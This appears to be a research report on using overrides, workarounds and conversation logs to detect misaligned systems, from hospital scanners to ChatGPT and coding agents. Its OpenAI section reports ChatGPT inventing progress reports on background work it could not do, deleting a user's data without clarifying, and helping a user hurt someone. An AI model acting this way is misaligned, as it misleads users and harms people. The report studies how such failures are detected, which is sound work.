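Hospitals introduced barcode scanners to help nurses give the right drug to the right patient, in the right dose, by the right route and at the right time. The nurse scans the drug's packaging and the patient's wristband, and the computer raises an alarm if they do not match the order. In *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008) studied these systems between 2003 and 2006, mainly at a 470-bed teaching hospital in the American Midwest and a group of four hospitals on the East Coast. They made 62 structured observations, shadowed 31 nurses, interviewed 29, attended staff meetings and took part in a formal analysis of what could go wrong. They also reviewed a month of computer records covering more than 300,000 doses.

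The researchers found 15 kinds of workaround. Some nurses made extra copies of patients' wristband barcodes and stuck them to doorjambs, carts or the scanner itself, or wore several on a sleeve, so that they could scan a patient's barcode without going to the bedside. Others carried several patients' medicines at once, or scanned one packet twice instead of scanning two. Some muted the alarm because they feared it would disturb patients.

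Many of the 31 causes that Koppel and colleagues identified were mundane, though a manager who knew only that nurses bypassed the scanner might conclude that they were careless or resented the checks. Patients had chewed or soaked their wristbands. Batteries died, and some computer carts were too big for the patients' rooms. On some drug packets, the label reminding staff to scan the barcode covered it. A few nurses trusted the scanner too much, and stopped comparing the packet with the medication list by eye because they expected the alarm to catch any mistake. Koppel and colleagues connected a single act, giving a drug without scanning it, to 19 of the 31 causes.

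The computer logs were a poor substitute for direct observation. When a nurse gives a drug without a confirming scan, the system logs an override and asks for a reason. Nurses overrode the check for 10.3% of drug administrations and 4.2% of patient identifications. Of the 31,772 drug overrides with a reason clear enough to code, 24,620 (77%) amounted to "it would not scan". The log does not show whether the cause was a torn barcode, a faulty scanner or a nurse in a hurry. Many workarounds left no override. If a nurse scans the spare barcode on the doorjamb, the log records a successful match, as if the nurse had complied. Koppel and colleagues list the logs as a source for only three of the 15 kinds of workaround.

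Very little of this evidence points to a wrong objective. Nurses and designers both wanted the right drug to reach the right patient, and the scanners helped. In one later year at the four East Coast hospitals, 23,828 alerts about a mismatched drug or patient apparently led nurses to change what they were about to do. Better batteries and smaller carts would remove much of the avoidance without changing the objective.

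The cases involving doses are less clear. If the order was for 40 mg and the pharmacy sent two 20-mg tablets, the nurse had the right dose, but the scanner accepted only a single 40-mg tablet. If the order was for 4 mg of morphine and the syringe held 10 mg, the system recorded 10 mg unless the nurse took extra steps to correct this. In both cases the system used the code on the packet as a proxy for the amount of drug the patient received. A scanner that read codes more reliably would still have rejected the two tablets. These overrides are therefore evidence of a faulty specification, but mismatched doses and formulations accounted for only 1,098 of the coded drug overrides, or about 3%.

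*Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, a 2025 review of qualitative studies, lists similar obstacles: drugs and wristbands without working barcodes, inflexible software and distractions on the ward.

### Overridden drug alerts

Watching a nurse skip a scan can show why she did it, but not whether she was right. Some studies of drug alerts deal with this by having reviewers judge individual decisions. When a doctor prescribes by computer, software can warn that the new drug interacts with another one or does not suit the patient's kidneys. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) note in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* that numerous studies have found doctors often override these warnings.

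*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined drug interaction alerts from 2009 through 2011 at primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. Prescribers accepted 40% of the 24,849 alerts. The researchers reviewed eight randomly chosen overrides from each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates. They considered 338 of these 496 overrides (68%) appropriate. The others exposed patients to dangers such as a sharp fall in blood pressure or damage to the heart.

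*Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* describes a similar review of alerts about kidney function. Prescribers overrode 3,221 of 4,120 alerts (78%). Reviewers checked 289 of the overrides against medical records and found only 85 (29%) appropriate. In most of the appropriate overrides, the patient's kidney function had temporarily dipped below the drug's threshold or was fluctuating around it.

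Doctors overrode the kidney alerts more often, and with less justification, than the interaction alerts. A developer who used the override rate to decide which alerts were worst would have wrongly started with the kidney alerts. The size of the gap is uncertain because it depends on the reviewers' criteria and on which prescribers they sampled. Reviewers also can't know everything the doctor knew at the time.

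Some doctors' overrides provide almost no evidence about whether an alert was wrong. The 25 prescribers who overrode the most kidney alerts dismissed 95% of them. Suppose half the alerts they saw were mistaken. Even if they dismissed all of those, they must also have dismissed 90% of the correct ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of only 1.1. A doctor who dismisses nearly everything will also sometimes be right by luck. One answer is to judge the alert and the response separately. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022) set out to do this with hospital data from Saudi Arabia in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*.

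Override counts may be too low. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* (2022) reports that many doctors appeared to comply with an alert and then prescribed the same thing again. An earlier study by the same researchers counted an override only when the doctor left the order unchanged at the time of the alert. The 2022 study also counts an identical prescription for the same patient within 48 hours.

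An appropriate override shows that the alert was wrong for that patient, but its objective may still have been right. An alert with the same objective could take account of a patient's earlier kidney tests and ignore a temporary dip. The objective of the whole set of alerts is more doubtful. If the software is designed to flag every possible risk, a more capable version would find more risks and interrupt doctors more often. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* cautions that too many alerts can lead doctors to ignore the important ones, so software that was better at flagging every risk could make patients less safe.

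### Packers who chose a different box

Researchers changed a packing algorithm at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, because warehouse workers were quietly departing from its instructions. For each order, the software told a packer which box to use and how to pack the items to minimise empty space. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, found that packers departed from the instructions for 5.8% of packages. Imdahl (2023), in *Human-AI Interaction in Supply Chain Decision-Making*, summarises the study and adds that about three-quarters of these packers took a larger box than recommended, and that switching boxes increased packing time by about 50%.

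Sun and colleagues distinguish two reasons packers deviate from the algorithm. In an *information deviation*, the packer knows something the algorithm does not and finds a better solution. For example, a packer can feel that a coat will fold flat, while a program that has only the coat's listed dimensions might reserve too much space for it. In a *complexity deviation*, the packer is unable or unwilling to reproduce the algorithm's arrangement. This can happen when an order has many items or items with unusual shapes (Miller, 2020, *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making*). The items would fit in the recommended box, but the packer would first have to work out how to arrange them.

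The coat example shows a lack of ability, because the same algorithm with the same objective would have chosen the smaller box if it had better data. The complexity deviations show a problem with the objective. A more powerful algorithm that also minimised empty space would find even tighter arrangements, which would be even harder to pack. Alibaba wanted orders packed cheaply, which depends on the packers' time as well as the boxes, but the algorithm's objective covered only the boxes. Some complexity deviations may have been plain reluctance, since Sun and colleagues include "aversion" among the causes, but reluctance also adds time, which the original objective left out.

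The researchers trained a model to predict which orders would lead a packer to switch to a larger box, and changed the software to recommend a larger box for those orders from the start, rather than recommending stricter supervision. They tested the change by randomly assigning orders to the new algorithm or the old one. The experiment ran for two weeks in 2018 and involved 757 workers and 782,360 packages, according to another version of the paper's abstract, listed under Van Mieghem, Sun and colleagues (2022). Among packages for which the model predicted a switch, the rate of switching to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%. (The other version gives 30.1% and 24.5%, almost the same drop.) Miller reports that the change could save Alibaba more than $2.6 million a year, even though it may increase spending on boxes.

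The fall in packing time is better evidence of an improvement than the fall in switching. An algorithm that always recommended the largest available box would eliminate switching to larger boxes, but it would waste a great deal of cardboard. Because the researchers also measured packing time, they could tell that the new algorithm had made the work easier as well as reducing switching.

Fewer switches probably explain only part of the time saved. If a switch adds 50% to packing time, reducing the rate from 29.5% to 23.8% should shorten the average by about 2.5%, less than the 4.5% observed. The 50% figure is rough, but the rest of the saving may have come from packers who would otherwise have struggled to use the smaller box. If so, the packers who ignored the instructions revealed a difficulty that others had put up with, and a log of deviations alone would have missed the packers who complied.

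Even with the new algorithm, packers still switched to a larger box for nearly a quarter of the targeted packages. The model predicted only switches to larger boxes, so the algorithm could not use cases where a packer noticed that a smaller box would do.

People can make worse decisions when they override an algorithm. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges who received algorithmic recommendations on bail. When overriding the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it would have, and most did no better than if they had chosen at random which recommendations to override. If a developer had used the method from the warehouse to predict and accommodate these overrides, the recommendations would probably have become worse. The method needs a measure of success that does not depend on whether people comply.

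### Drivers who switch off warnings

Researchers can easily tell when drivers have disabled a feature in their car, because many systems keep their last setting and show it on the dashboard or in a menu. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation funded by insurers, has checked these settings at dealerships while cars were in for servicing. The Day's *Drivers often turn off lane departure systems out of irritation* (2017) reports that in an early study of 184 Hondas, only a third had lane departure warning turned on, while all but one had forward collision warning on. A general dislike of warnings cannot explain the difference, because both systems were in the same cars with the same drivers.

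ITS International describes a likely reason drivers turn off lane departure warnings. The system uses a camera to find the lane markings and the turn signal to tell whether the driver means to cross them. Many people change lanes without signalling, so they get warnings that seem false to them. Ian Reagan, the IIHS scientist who led the study, feared that drivers would see the feature as a "turn-signal nanny".

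In 2016, IIHS researchers looked at 938 vehicles from nine makers. *Drivers' use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention* (Cox, Reagan and Cicchino, 2024) reports on 2,384 vehicles from six makers, observed in 2023 at ten dealerships around Washington, D.C. The table gives the share of equipped vehicles with each feature turned on. The 2023 front crash figure is for automatic braking.

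| Feature | 2016 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Blind spot monitoring | 99% | not studied |
| Front crash prevention | 93% | 93% |
| Lane departure warning or prevention | 51% | 87% |
| Visual speed warning | not studied | 70% |
| Audible speed warning | not studied | 14% |

IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* says carmakers have largely solved the problem of annoying lane alerts. Some evidence supports this. Most of the makers in the 2023 study vibrate the steering wheel instead of beeping, and the two that still rely mainly on sound, Hyundai and Kia, had the highest share of systems turned off. The system could also steer or brake gently to keep the car in its lane in 99% of the vehicles, up from 44% in 2016. If drivers accept a system with the same aim once it works better and irritates them less, they avoided the earlier versions because of poor execution.

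However, some of the increase has other causes. The share of lane systems turned on ranged from 56% to 99% across makers, and Mazda and Volvo, both near the top of that range, each supplied about a third of the 2023 sample. Activation also rose separately at Ford, Honda and Volvo, so the mix of makers doesn't explain the whole increase. Lane systems were 15% more likely to be on if drivers had to use a settings menu to turn them off instead of pressing one button. Cox and colleagues present this as a design change that has encouraged use. It may well prevent crashes, but some of the drivers counted in the 87% might leave the system on only because the menu is tedious.

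The count of drivers with lane assistance on may include some who regularly turn it off. Some Mazdas have a button that turns lane assistance off until the car next starts, as well as a permanent setting in a menu. The researchers recorded the menu setting, so a driver who pressed the button every morning would count as having the system on.

The same problem is worse for automatic emergency braking. The carmakers in the study have mostly either removed the option to turn it off or made it come back on with each start, so Cox and colleagues could examine the setting on only 293 vehicles. Among the Ford F-150 pickups in this group, 14% had the system off, but Ford allows this because owners may attach equipment such as a snow plough to the front bumper. Even these few cases may therefore have nothing to do with how well the braking works.

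Drivers may also never have chosen the settings that the researchers found. The 2017 Mazda CX-5 comes with the speed limit display on and the speed warning off, according to its owner's manual. If this is true of the other Mazdas in the study, it helps explain why 77% had the display on, 22% had the visual warning on and only 2% had the audible one. Counting the remaining drivers as having rejected the warning would be wrong for many of them.

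Speed warnings come closer to a conflict over objectives than lane warnings. The system is meant to keep drivers within the legal limit, but many want to go a little faster, and more accurate detection would not make them happier. In a survey cited by Cox and colleagues, 80% of drivers said they would accept an audible alert at 10 miles per hour over the limit, but only 30% would accept one at 1 or 2 over. On the Mazda and Honda models with known factory settings, warnings begin at the limit. Yet Cox and colleagues also cite an estimate that widespread use of audible warnings would reduce fatal crashes by about 5%. A driver who turns the warning off shows that it conflicts with what she wants at that moment, but her choice doesn't show whether it serves her needs.

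### Reasons, and who gives them

Cox and colleagues recorded settings on thousands of cars but did not ask the drivers about them, so the explanation that alerts were annoying comes mainly from other surveys. People may not do what they say in surveys they would do. In one survey, over 60% of drivers said they would be open to leaving an audible speed warning on, but the warning was on in 14% of the cars that had one. Factory settings may explain part of that gap.

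Explanations from people who have overridden a system are more useful, though they can be self-serving. BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* reports that Amazon warehouse managers repeatedly overrode an AI system that recommended staffing levels. *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs*, an item in the Shopifreaks newsletter, suggests why. It relays complaints that the system recommended staff cuts after a brief dip in package numbers. One manager doubted that the system accounted for how much workers differ in their physical ability to do a particular job. If these accounts are accurate, the overrides resemble the information deviations at Alibaba.

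But the managers had an interest in the outcome. BGR reports that they distrusted the system particularly when it seemed to leave their own areas short of people. An algorithm that moves workers to wherever the warehouse as a whole most needs them will look wrong to a manager who loses some. The managers may also have lost faith in it after seeing it make a few mistakes. To find out who was right, Amazon could follow the recommendations on randomly chosen shifts, allow overrides on others, and compare the whole building's output. According to Shopifreaks, Amazon has instead decided to make managers comply, and one of its planning documents calls enforcement "our highest-leverage mechanism". If managers are forced to stop overriding the system, Amazon will lose its best clue to where the recommendations go wrong.

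Some of these difficulties remain when researchers observe in person. The nurses in the barcode study knew they were being watched, and Koppel and colleagues expect that this made them follow the rules more closely than usual. *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* used disguised observation in four Dutch hospitals between 2014 and 2016. This should reduce the distortion, but a disguised observer can't easily stop a nurse to ask why she used a workaround. Koppel and colleagues also warn that some workarounds may have become so routine that staff regarded them as best practice, in which case neither observation nor interviews would have identified them as workarounds.

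This kind of work is slow, so it tends to cover few people and places. Koppel and colleagues observed nurses in two hospitals and could not determine which workarounds caused the most errors. Combining many small studies would help if they counted the same thing, but *Conceptualizing Workarounds* (Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk, 2019) found that researchers have used the word for different phenomena. The Dutch study, for instance, defines workarounds as informal and temporary practices, while Koppel and colleagues include any departure from the rules or the designers' intentions, however long-standing. A nurse who has worn the same spare barcodes on her belt for a year might count under the second definition but not the first.

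## What conversation logs show about dissatisfaction and misaligned answers

A company that runs a search engine or a chatbot can record millions of exchanges, but unlike a researcher observing a hospital ward, it can rarely ask users what they meant. Researchers have therefore tried to infer dissatisfaction from the logs, mainly from whether users type anything more and what they type. This problem arose with search engines long before it did with chatbots.

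### Reworded searches and searches without a click

Suppose someone who wants a map of Louisiana searches for "la map", gets maps of Los Angeles, and types "Louisiana map" a few seconds later. The second query is a *reformulation*, a new attempt at the same goal, and it suggests that the first attempt failed. In *Beyond Clicks*, Hassan, Shi and colleagues (2013) proposed that if a user enters a similar query within about five minutes, the first one probably failed to satisfy them. They compared this rule with clicks in a week of search logs. When two queries shared a word and came within five minutes of each other, users were 30% less likely than average to have clicked on a result of the first query and stayed away for at least 30 seconds. When the queries shared a word but came further apart, users were 40% more likely than average to have done so. In these cases the user may have liked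 the first results, as when a parent searches for "christmas crafts for kids" and later for "easy snowman christmas crafts".

Hassan and colleagues then had at least three judges examine each of about 6,000 pairs of queries and decide whether the first query had satisfied the user. A program that used only the relationship between the two queries found 68% of the users the judges considered dissatisfied, and the judges agreed on 98% of the users it labeled dissatisfied. A program that treated any click as a sign of satisfaction was right only 39% of the time.

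The 98% figure overstates the program's reliability for two reasons. The judges could see the second query when they assessed the first, so they probably relied on the same clue as the program. Dissatisfied users also made up about 60% of the sample, judging by the published error rates. The program wrongly flagged about 3% of satisfied users and was about 24 times as likely to flag a dissatisfied one. If only 10% of users had been dissatisfied, about 73% of its flags would have been correct, which is still strong evidence by the standards of this subject.

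Searchers' own ratings show a similar but weaker trend. In a separate set of search tasks, people reported success in 90% of those that took one query and still reported it in 71% of those that took five.

The rule doesn't help when there is no second query, which was the case for about a third of the queries in the logs. Search companies used to count a query with no click and no follow-up as a failure. In *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search*, Li, Huffman and Tokuda (2009) pointed out that the user may have left because the answer was already on the results page, which they called *good abandonment*. For example, someone who searches for the weather in New York and sees the forecast has no reason to click.

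To estimate how common this is, they read samples of abandoned Google queries from the United States, Japan and China and judged how many a results page could answer in principle. The share ranged from 19% for computers in Japan to 55% for phones in the United States. They then looked at the actual results pages and judged that these had clearly or possibly answered about 70% of the answerable phone queries and 56% of the answerable computer queries. The figures are rough because the researchers, who worked at Google, had to guess what each user wanted.

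In *Detecting Good Abandonment in Mobile Search*, Williams, Kiseleva and colleagues (2016) gave 60 people five tasks on a phone, such as converting a measurement or finding a sports score, and asked whether they were satisfied. People clicked nothing after 576 of their 607 queries, yet they were satisfied with 194 of 274 tasks (71%). The rate in ordinary use is likely to be lower, because the researchers had chosen tasks with short answers. They also tried to recognise good abandonment, where a user is satisfied without clicking, from how people moved around the page, and were right 75% of the time. People who swiped more were slightly less satisfied, but total time on the page had no significant relationship to satisfaction.

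A chatbot puts nearly all its answers on the page, so most successful conversations with one end the way a good abandonment does.

### Rephrased voice commands

People also rephrase their requests to voice assistants. Awadallah, Kulkarni and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing and Predicting Voice Query Reformulation*, note that users do this either because the system misheard them or because it heard them correctly but could not do what they wanted. Both are failures of ability, and Amazon found a way to use the rephrasing to correct them.

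Ponnusamy, Ghias and colleagues describe the method, which Amazon built into its assistant Alexa, in *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents* (2019). They grouped a customer's requests into one session if no more than 45 seconds passed between them. A session counted as a failure if the customer ended it by telling Alexa to stop or by giving up after Alexa had said it could not help. All other sessions counted as successes.

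They then pooled three months of sessions from millions of customers. Suppose 100 people ask for the band Imagine Dragons and Alexa transcribes each request as "play maj and dragons". All of them fail at first, but 60 go on to say "play imagine dragons" more clearly, and 54 of those get their music. The chance of succeeding through the second request is 0.6 × 0.9, or 0.54, compared with zero for the first request alone. Whenever another request has a better chance by this measure, Alexa silently substitutes it for the original.

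In a randomised comparison lasting more than two weeks, the substitutions reduced the rate of failed requests by over 30%. Substitutions that clearly helped outnumbered those that clearly made things worse by 11.8 to 1. Amazon used another model to identify failed requests, so these figures depend on that model's accuracy.

The mistakes show how logs can be misread. When customers asked for Lil Wayne's album "Carter Five", Alexa learned to play "Carter Four". Ponnusamy and colleagues suggest that the original request had not worked for some time, so people asked for something similar instead. In the log, this looks just like a correction, because a successful request follows a failed one. But these customers had settled for a different album, and the system then played it for people who could have had the one they asked for. A related problem arises when every session without a visible failure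 is counted as a success, because a customer who gets the wrong song and lets it play is recorded as satisfied.

The substitutions also change how later logs should be read. Ponnusamy, Mathialagan and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI*. Alexa misheard requests for Lorde's song "Team" as "play theme", then learned to replace "play theme" with the correct request. Customers stopped rephrasing, so "play theme" began to look like a successful request that needed no replacement. The system dropped the replacement, customers started rephrasing again, and the cycle repeated. An engineer who saw only the logs from when customers weren't rephrasing might have concluded that the recogniser had improved.

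Rephrasing is most useful as evidence when someone also works out its cause. *Exploring User Dissatisfaction* (Mahato, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) describes a smartphone assistant whose developers used one program to find conversations with dissatisfied users and another to sort them by problem. Five types of problem covered about 62% of these conversations. The share of tasks the assistant completed rose from 83.1% to 92.6% in under two years, although other improvements may have contributed.

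### Complaints to chatbots

Chatbot users can explain what went wrong in far more detail than someone asking Alexa for a song. Liu and colleagues studied this feedback in two public collections of conversations, WildChat and LMSYS. WildChat comes from people who used OpenAI's GPT models for free in exchange for sharing their chats. LMSYS comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models, so many of its users are testing a model rather than trying to get something done.

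Following earlier work by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, the researchers divided feedback into praise and four negative types. The negative types are rephrasing the request, pointing out that the answer was wrong, pointing this out and explaining how to fix it, and asking for something that was missing. This report counts most of this negative feedback as pushback, which is easier to see than avoidance. Some of it is still hard to classify. For example, a user who asks the assistant to label the axis of a plot may be complaining that the label is missing or may have only just thought of adding one.

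They labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations, 75 from LMSYS and 34 from WildChat. Two of them independently labelled about half the conversations. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is no better than chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.70 on whether a message contained feedback, 0.74 on whether it was positive, negative or neither, and 0.60 on the exact type. Careful readers can therefore mostly agree on what counts as a complaint. Negative feedback was frequent in later messages and praise was rare. However, Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already found feedback in the LMSYS conversations, so we cannot use them to estimate how often users complain in general.

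GPT-4o-mini did much worse than the human readers when Liu and colleagues asked it to find the feedback. On an easier test, with short extracts that all ended in feedback, it found 69% of the cases and made no false identifications. On the 109 full conversations, it found 36% of the real cases (its *recall*), and 61% of its identifications were correct (its *precision*).

Even 61% may be no better than chance. According to the paper's table of hits and misses, two-thirds of the messages in the harder test contained feedback, so a program that picked messages at random would have been right 67% of the time. Another table in the paper implies a much smaller share of feedback, which makes the comparison uncertain. But that table also shows that only 30% of the messages the model labelled as negative really were, so most of the messages a company counted as complaints this way would not be complaints.

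Liu and colleagues looked for refusals among answers that drew complaints, answers that drew praise and randomly chosen answers. Refusals made up a similar share of each group, always less than 3%, so they explain few of the complaints in these logs. They may explain more of the cases where users left, because a user who gives up after a refusal sends no further message to classify.

Praise was a poor sign of a good answer. The requests behind praised answers scored slightly higher on an automatic measure of toxicity than randomly chosen requests. Some of these users were pleased that the model had not refused something improper. On LMSYS, many were trying to break the model's safety rules and praised it to encourage it to go further. The requests behind praised answers scored worst for quality on LMSYS but best on WildChat, perhaps because WildChat users were thanking the model for handling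 demanding work.

Researchers' choices about which conversations to include can hide this pattern. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) analyses 100,000 English WildChat conversations, after removing those that ended in an immediate refusal and those tagged as adversarial or explicit. These exclusions make sense for a study of ordinary use, but they also remove many of the users whose satisfaction should worry a developer.

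Liu and colleagues also used the complaints to try to improve small models. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers, either from the original request alone or from the request and the complaint together, and trained the small models on them. Training Vicuna-7b on answers based on complaints in WildChat raised its score on a set of short questions to 6.86, compared with 6.19 for training on new answers to randomly chosen requests. On longer and more detailed questions, its score fell from 28.7 to 23.4. The researchers suspect that a model trained to guess unspoken wishes may follow explicit instructions less closely.

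Another of their tests, which used a scoring model to compare the two kinds of new answer on LMSYS, supports this explanation. When the model was given only the original request, it rated the answer that took account of the complaint higher 19% of the time. When it was also given the complaint, the figure rose to 48%. Many complaints seem to have added a requirement that the original request had not mentioned. An assistant that fails to infer such a requirement may have the right objective but lack information, like the packing software that had no information about coats folding.

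### Comparing the signs with users' own judgements

Outsiders who read a conversation may misjudge how the user felt about it. In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) avoided this by using 107 English ChatGPT conversations in which the users themselves had marked the answers that dissatisfied them. The researchers tested whether a program could identify these answers from the user's next message.

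About 17.8% of the 824 messages followed a dissatisfying answer. The researchers scored each program by its average precision as it flagged more and more messages, so random guessing would score 17.8% and perfect detection 100%. The best program scored 33.2%, and GPT-5.1 reached 26.1% at most. A small program that saw only the assistant's answer scored 32.0%, and adding the user's reaction barely improved its score.

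Some errors came from changes of subject. One user pasted a line of code after an answer about how to build a search function, and GPT-5.1 misclassified the shift as dissatisfaction. Other messages can only be understood from the earlier conversation. For example, a user who had asked for an Instagram profile for a watch shop replied "SHORTER". Comparing each message with the user's previous one raised one method's score from 20.0% to 32.8%.

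With so few conversations, the scores moved by several points depending on how the researchers divided the data, so the ranking of methods is not reliable. A bigger limitation is that the test could include a dissatisfying answer only if the user wrote something after it. It therefore missed users who were annoyed enough to leave at once, and they might have been the most dissatisfied.

In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied 372 professional developers who used Cider Chat, an assistant built into Google's internal code editor, over nine weeks in 2025. A language model rated the sentiment of each message that followed an answer. It classified about 7% of all messages as negative and about 1% as positive. Developers had clicked the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button for only 0.6%, so the sentiment ratings provided more than 13 times as many reactions to examine.

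Developers often paste error messages into the chat, and the model at first misclassified many of them as anger. The researchers added a step to separate the developer's own words from computer-generated text. Two of them then checked 50 messages in each category by hand and agreed with 85% of the negative labels, 75% of the neutral ones and 69% of the positive ones.

The figure for neutral messages matters most because they made up about 75% of the total. The researchers probably drew the sample from messages the model had called neutral. If so, a quarter of those messages were positive or negative, and the model missed sentiment in roughly 19% of all messages, more than twice the share in which it found sentiment.

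Nam and colleagues also checked whether unhappy developers stopped using the assistant. Those who wrote more negatively in the first four-week period were less likely to return in the next four, but the correlation was only 0.15, which accounts for about 2% of the variation. The correlation may be weak partly because the study included only people who had made more than ten requests, which excluded developers who tried the assistant twice and gave up. The researchers also warn that a developer may be annoyed by a correct answer or pleased by one with a subtle mistake.

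### Worsening sentiment and violations of OpenAI's rules

All these studies compare users' reactions with their satisfaction. OpenAI's *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) compares reactions with whether the assistant misbehaved, which makes it the most direct test of this report's question. Misbehavior was judged against the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. Its guidance includes being honest, acknowledging uncertainty and asking for clarification when a request is unclear.

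OpenAI used its reasoning models to search past ChatGPT conversations, from users whose settings allowed this, for signs that the user's mood had worsened. For each conversation with such signs, a model assessed whether ChatGPT had done anything misaligned that might have caused the change, and quoted the passages that supported its diagnosis. The models then grouped similar diagnoses so that staff could see recurring problems. Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were roughly twice as likely as others to contain violations of the Model Spec.

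In one conversation, ChatGPT repeatedly promised to work on something in the background and gave delivery times. The user waited for hours, grew frustrated and asked where the work was, and ChatGPT eventually said it could not do the work. In another, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete selected data but did not make clear whether to delete a few cells or whole rows. ChatGPT did not ask which the user meant and wrote code that deleted whole rows, and the user lost all their data.

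The Excel case looks like poor ability, since a more capable model with the same aim would have noticed the ambiguity and asked. The false promises are more worrying, because a model that aims to seem helpful could get better at inventing progress reports as it became more capable. Both kinds of failure count as violations of the Model Spec, so the doubled rate includes ordinary mistakes and signs of a wrong objective. Sheahan does not say how many there were of each.

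In a third conversation, the user wanted to make a girl they liked cry, and ChatGPT helped with increasingly harsh tactics. The user grew anxious because they were judging their own worth by whether she replied. The judge flagged the conversation for this anxiety and found that ChatGPT had broken the rule against negativity towards individuals, which protects the girl. The user had not objected to the advice, but their worsening mood led OpenAI to the problem.

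Such cases suggest that the topic of a conversation may explain part of the doubled rate. People who write about a painful relationship may become sadder whatever the assistant replies, and the assistant also has more opportunities in these conversations to break rules about harming others.

Conversation length may matter even more. At Google, Nam and colleagues found that conversations with negative sentiment averaged about ten turns, compared with about four for neutral ones. If every answer carried the same small risk of a violation, a ten-turn conversation would be about two and a half times as likely to contain one as a four-turn conversation. This difference in length alone could double the rate even if users never reacted to violations. Sheahan does not report a comparison between conversations of similar length or topic.

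OpenAI also checked whether the judges could recover known differences between its models from conversations alone. The problems they found in GPT-5 were more likely to involve tone than those in GPT-4o, which fits public complaints that GPT-5 was less warm. They also found that GPT-5 made fewer untrue statements and better handled requests that broke OpenAI's content policies. GPT-5.1 improved on GPT-5 in following instructions, conversational flow, honesty and correctness. These results match earlier user reports and OpenAI's release notes, which shows that the judges can detect real differences. But tone may make up a larger share of GPT-5's problems because the model made fewer false statements, so the results don't show that its tone was a bigger problem in absolute terms.

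Finally, Sheahan tested the judges on real conversations and people's attempts to provoke bad behaviour. The judges rated the severity of each problem from 0 to 7, and OpenAI compared their ratings with those of human experts. GPT-5 did better than the older o3, which did better than o1. GPT-5 also had the highest F1 score, which combines precision and recall, mostly because it found more of the real problems. But OpenAI had included a larger share of problems than ordinary traffic contains, which makes false alarms look rarer than they would be in practice.

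### How many flags would be false alarms

The doubled rate is easy to misread because Sheahan does not publish the rates behind it. The study also doesn't report how many conversations it compared or how often sentiment worsened, and it plots the F1 scores without giving their values. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of ordinary conversations and 4% of flagged ones contain a violation, and that the judges flag 1,000 of 10,000 conversations for worsening sentiment.

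| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| With a violation | 40 | 180 |
| Without a violation | 960 | 8,820 |

If OpenAI treated every flag as a violation, 96% of its flags would be false alarms. It would also miss 180 of the 220 violations (82%) because the user's mood did not worsen in those conversations. The likelihood ratio for a flag in this example is about 1.9, compared with 24 for reworded searches. If violations were ten times as common, occurring in 20% of unflagged conversations and 40% of flagged ones, 60% of flags would still be false alarms.

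At OpenAI, a judge examines each flagged conversation before diagnosing a problem. Suppose 40 of 1,000 flagged conversations contain real violations, compared with 20 of 1,000 unflagged ones. Suppose also that the judge recognises 80% of real violations and wrongly reports one in 5% of harmless conversations. Among the flagged conversations, it would correctly report 32 violations and wrongly report 48, so 40% of its reports would be right. Among the unflagged ones, it would correctly report 16 and wrongly report 49, so about 25% would be right. Starting with conversations where sentiment worsens would double the number of real violations found for the same amount of reading, but people would still need to check the reports.

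Sheahan says that sentiment guided the search and was not an optimisation target. A false alarm therefore wastes little more than the time OpenAI spends checking it.

The method's larger weakness is that it misses failures that don't upset the user. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) describes two kinds that may not. In a "confidence trap", the assistant states something false with unwarranted certainty and the user believes it. In a "silent mismatch", the assistant pursues a different goal from the user's, but its answer is plausible enough that neither of them notices. The second is close to what a wrong objective would look like in a single conversation. OpenAI's judges did find some problems that users seemed unaware of, but only in conversations where the user was already dissatisfied with something else. To find the rest, they would also have to read conversations that left the user satisfied.

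## What coding-agent logs record and miss

In an ordinary chat log, an answer the user discarded can look the same as one they used, but researchers can often tell the two apart in logs from coding agents. A *coding agent* is a language model that reads and edits the files of a software project, runs commands, and may work for many steps without asking. Its log records the developer's request, the agent's edits and commands, and the developer's replies. Developers also save their work in *commits*, dated snapshots of the project, so researchers can check which of the agent's lines ended up in the code.

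### How much of the agent's code developers keep

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from 589 users working on more than 700 public projects. The users had installed Entire.io, an open-source tool that records these sessions and links them to commits, and had chosen to make their records public. They are early adopters, and about 16% of the sessions come from Entire.io's own project.

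The researchers work out who wrote each line by replaying the agent's edits in order, starting from the project as it stood before the session. After each edit, they compare the file with its previous state and tag every new line as the agent's. They then check which tagged lines are in the commit. This worked for the 48% of sessions they could match to commits unambiguously.

Of the lines the agents wrote, 59.4% survived into commits. Developers deleted 29.8%, and the agents overwrote 8.1%, typically because the developer had told them to redo something. Developers overwrote the remaining 3% or so by hand.

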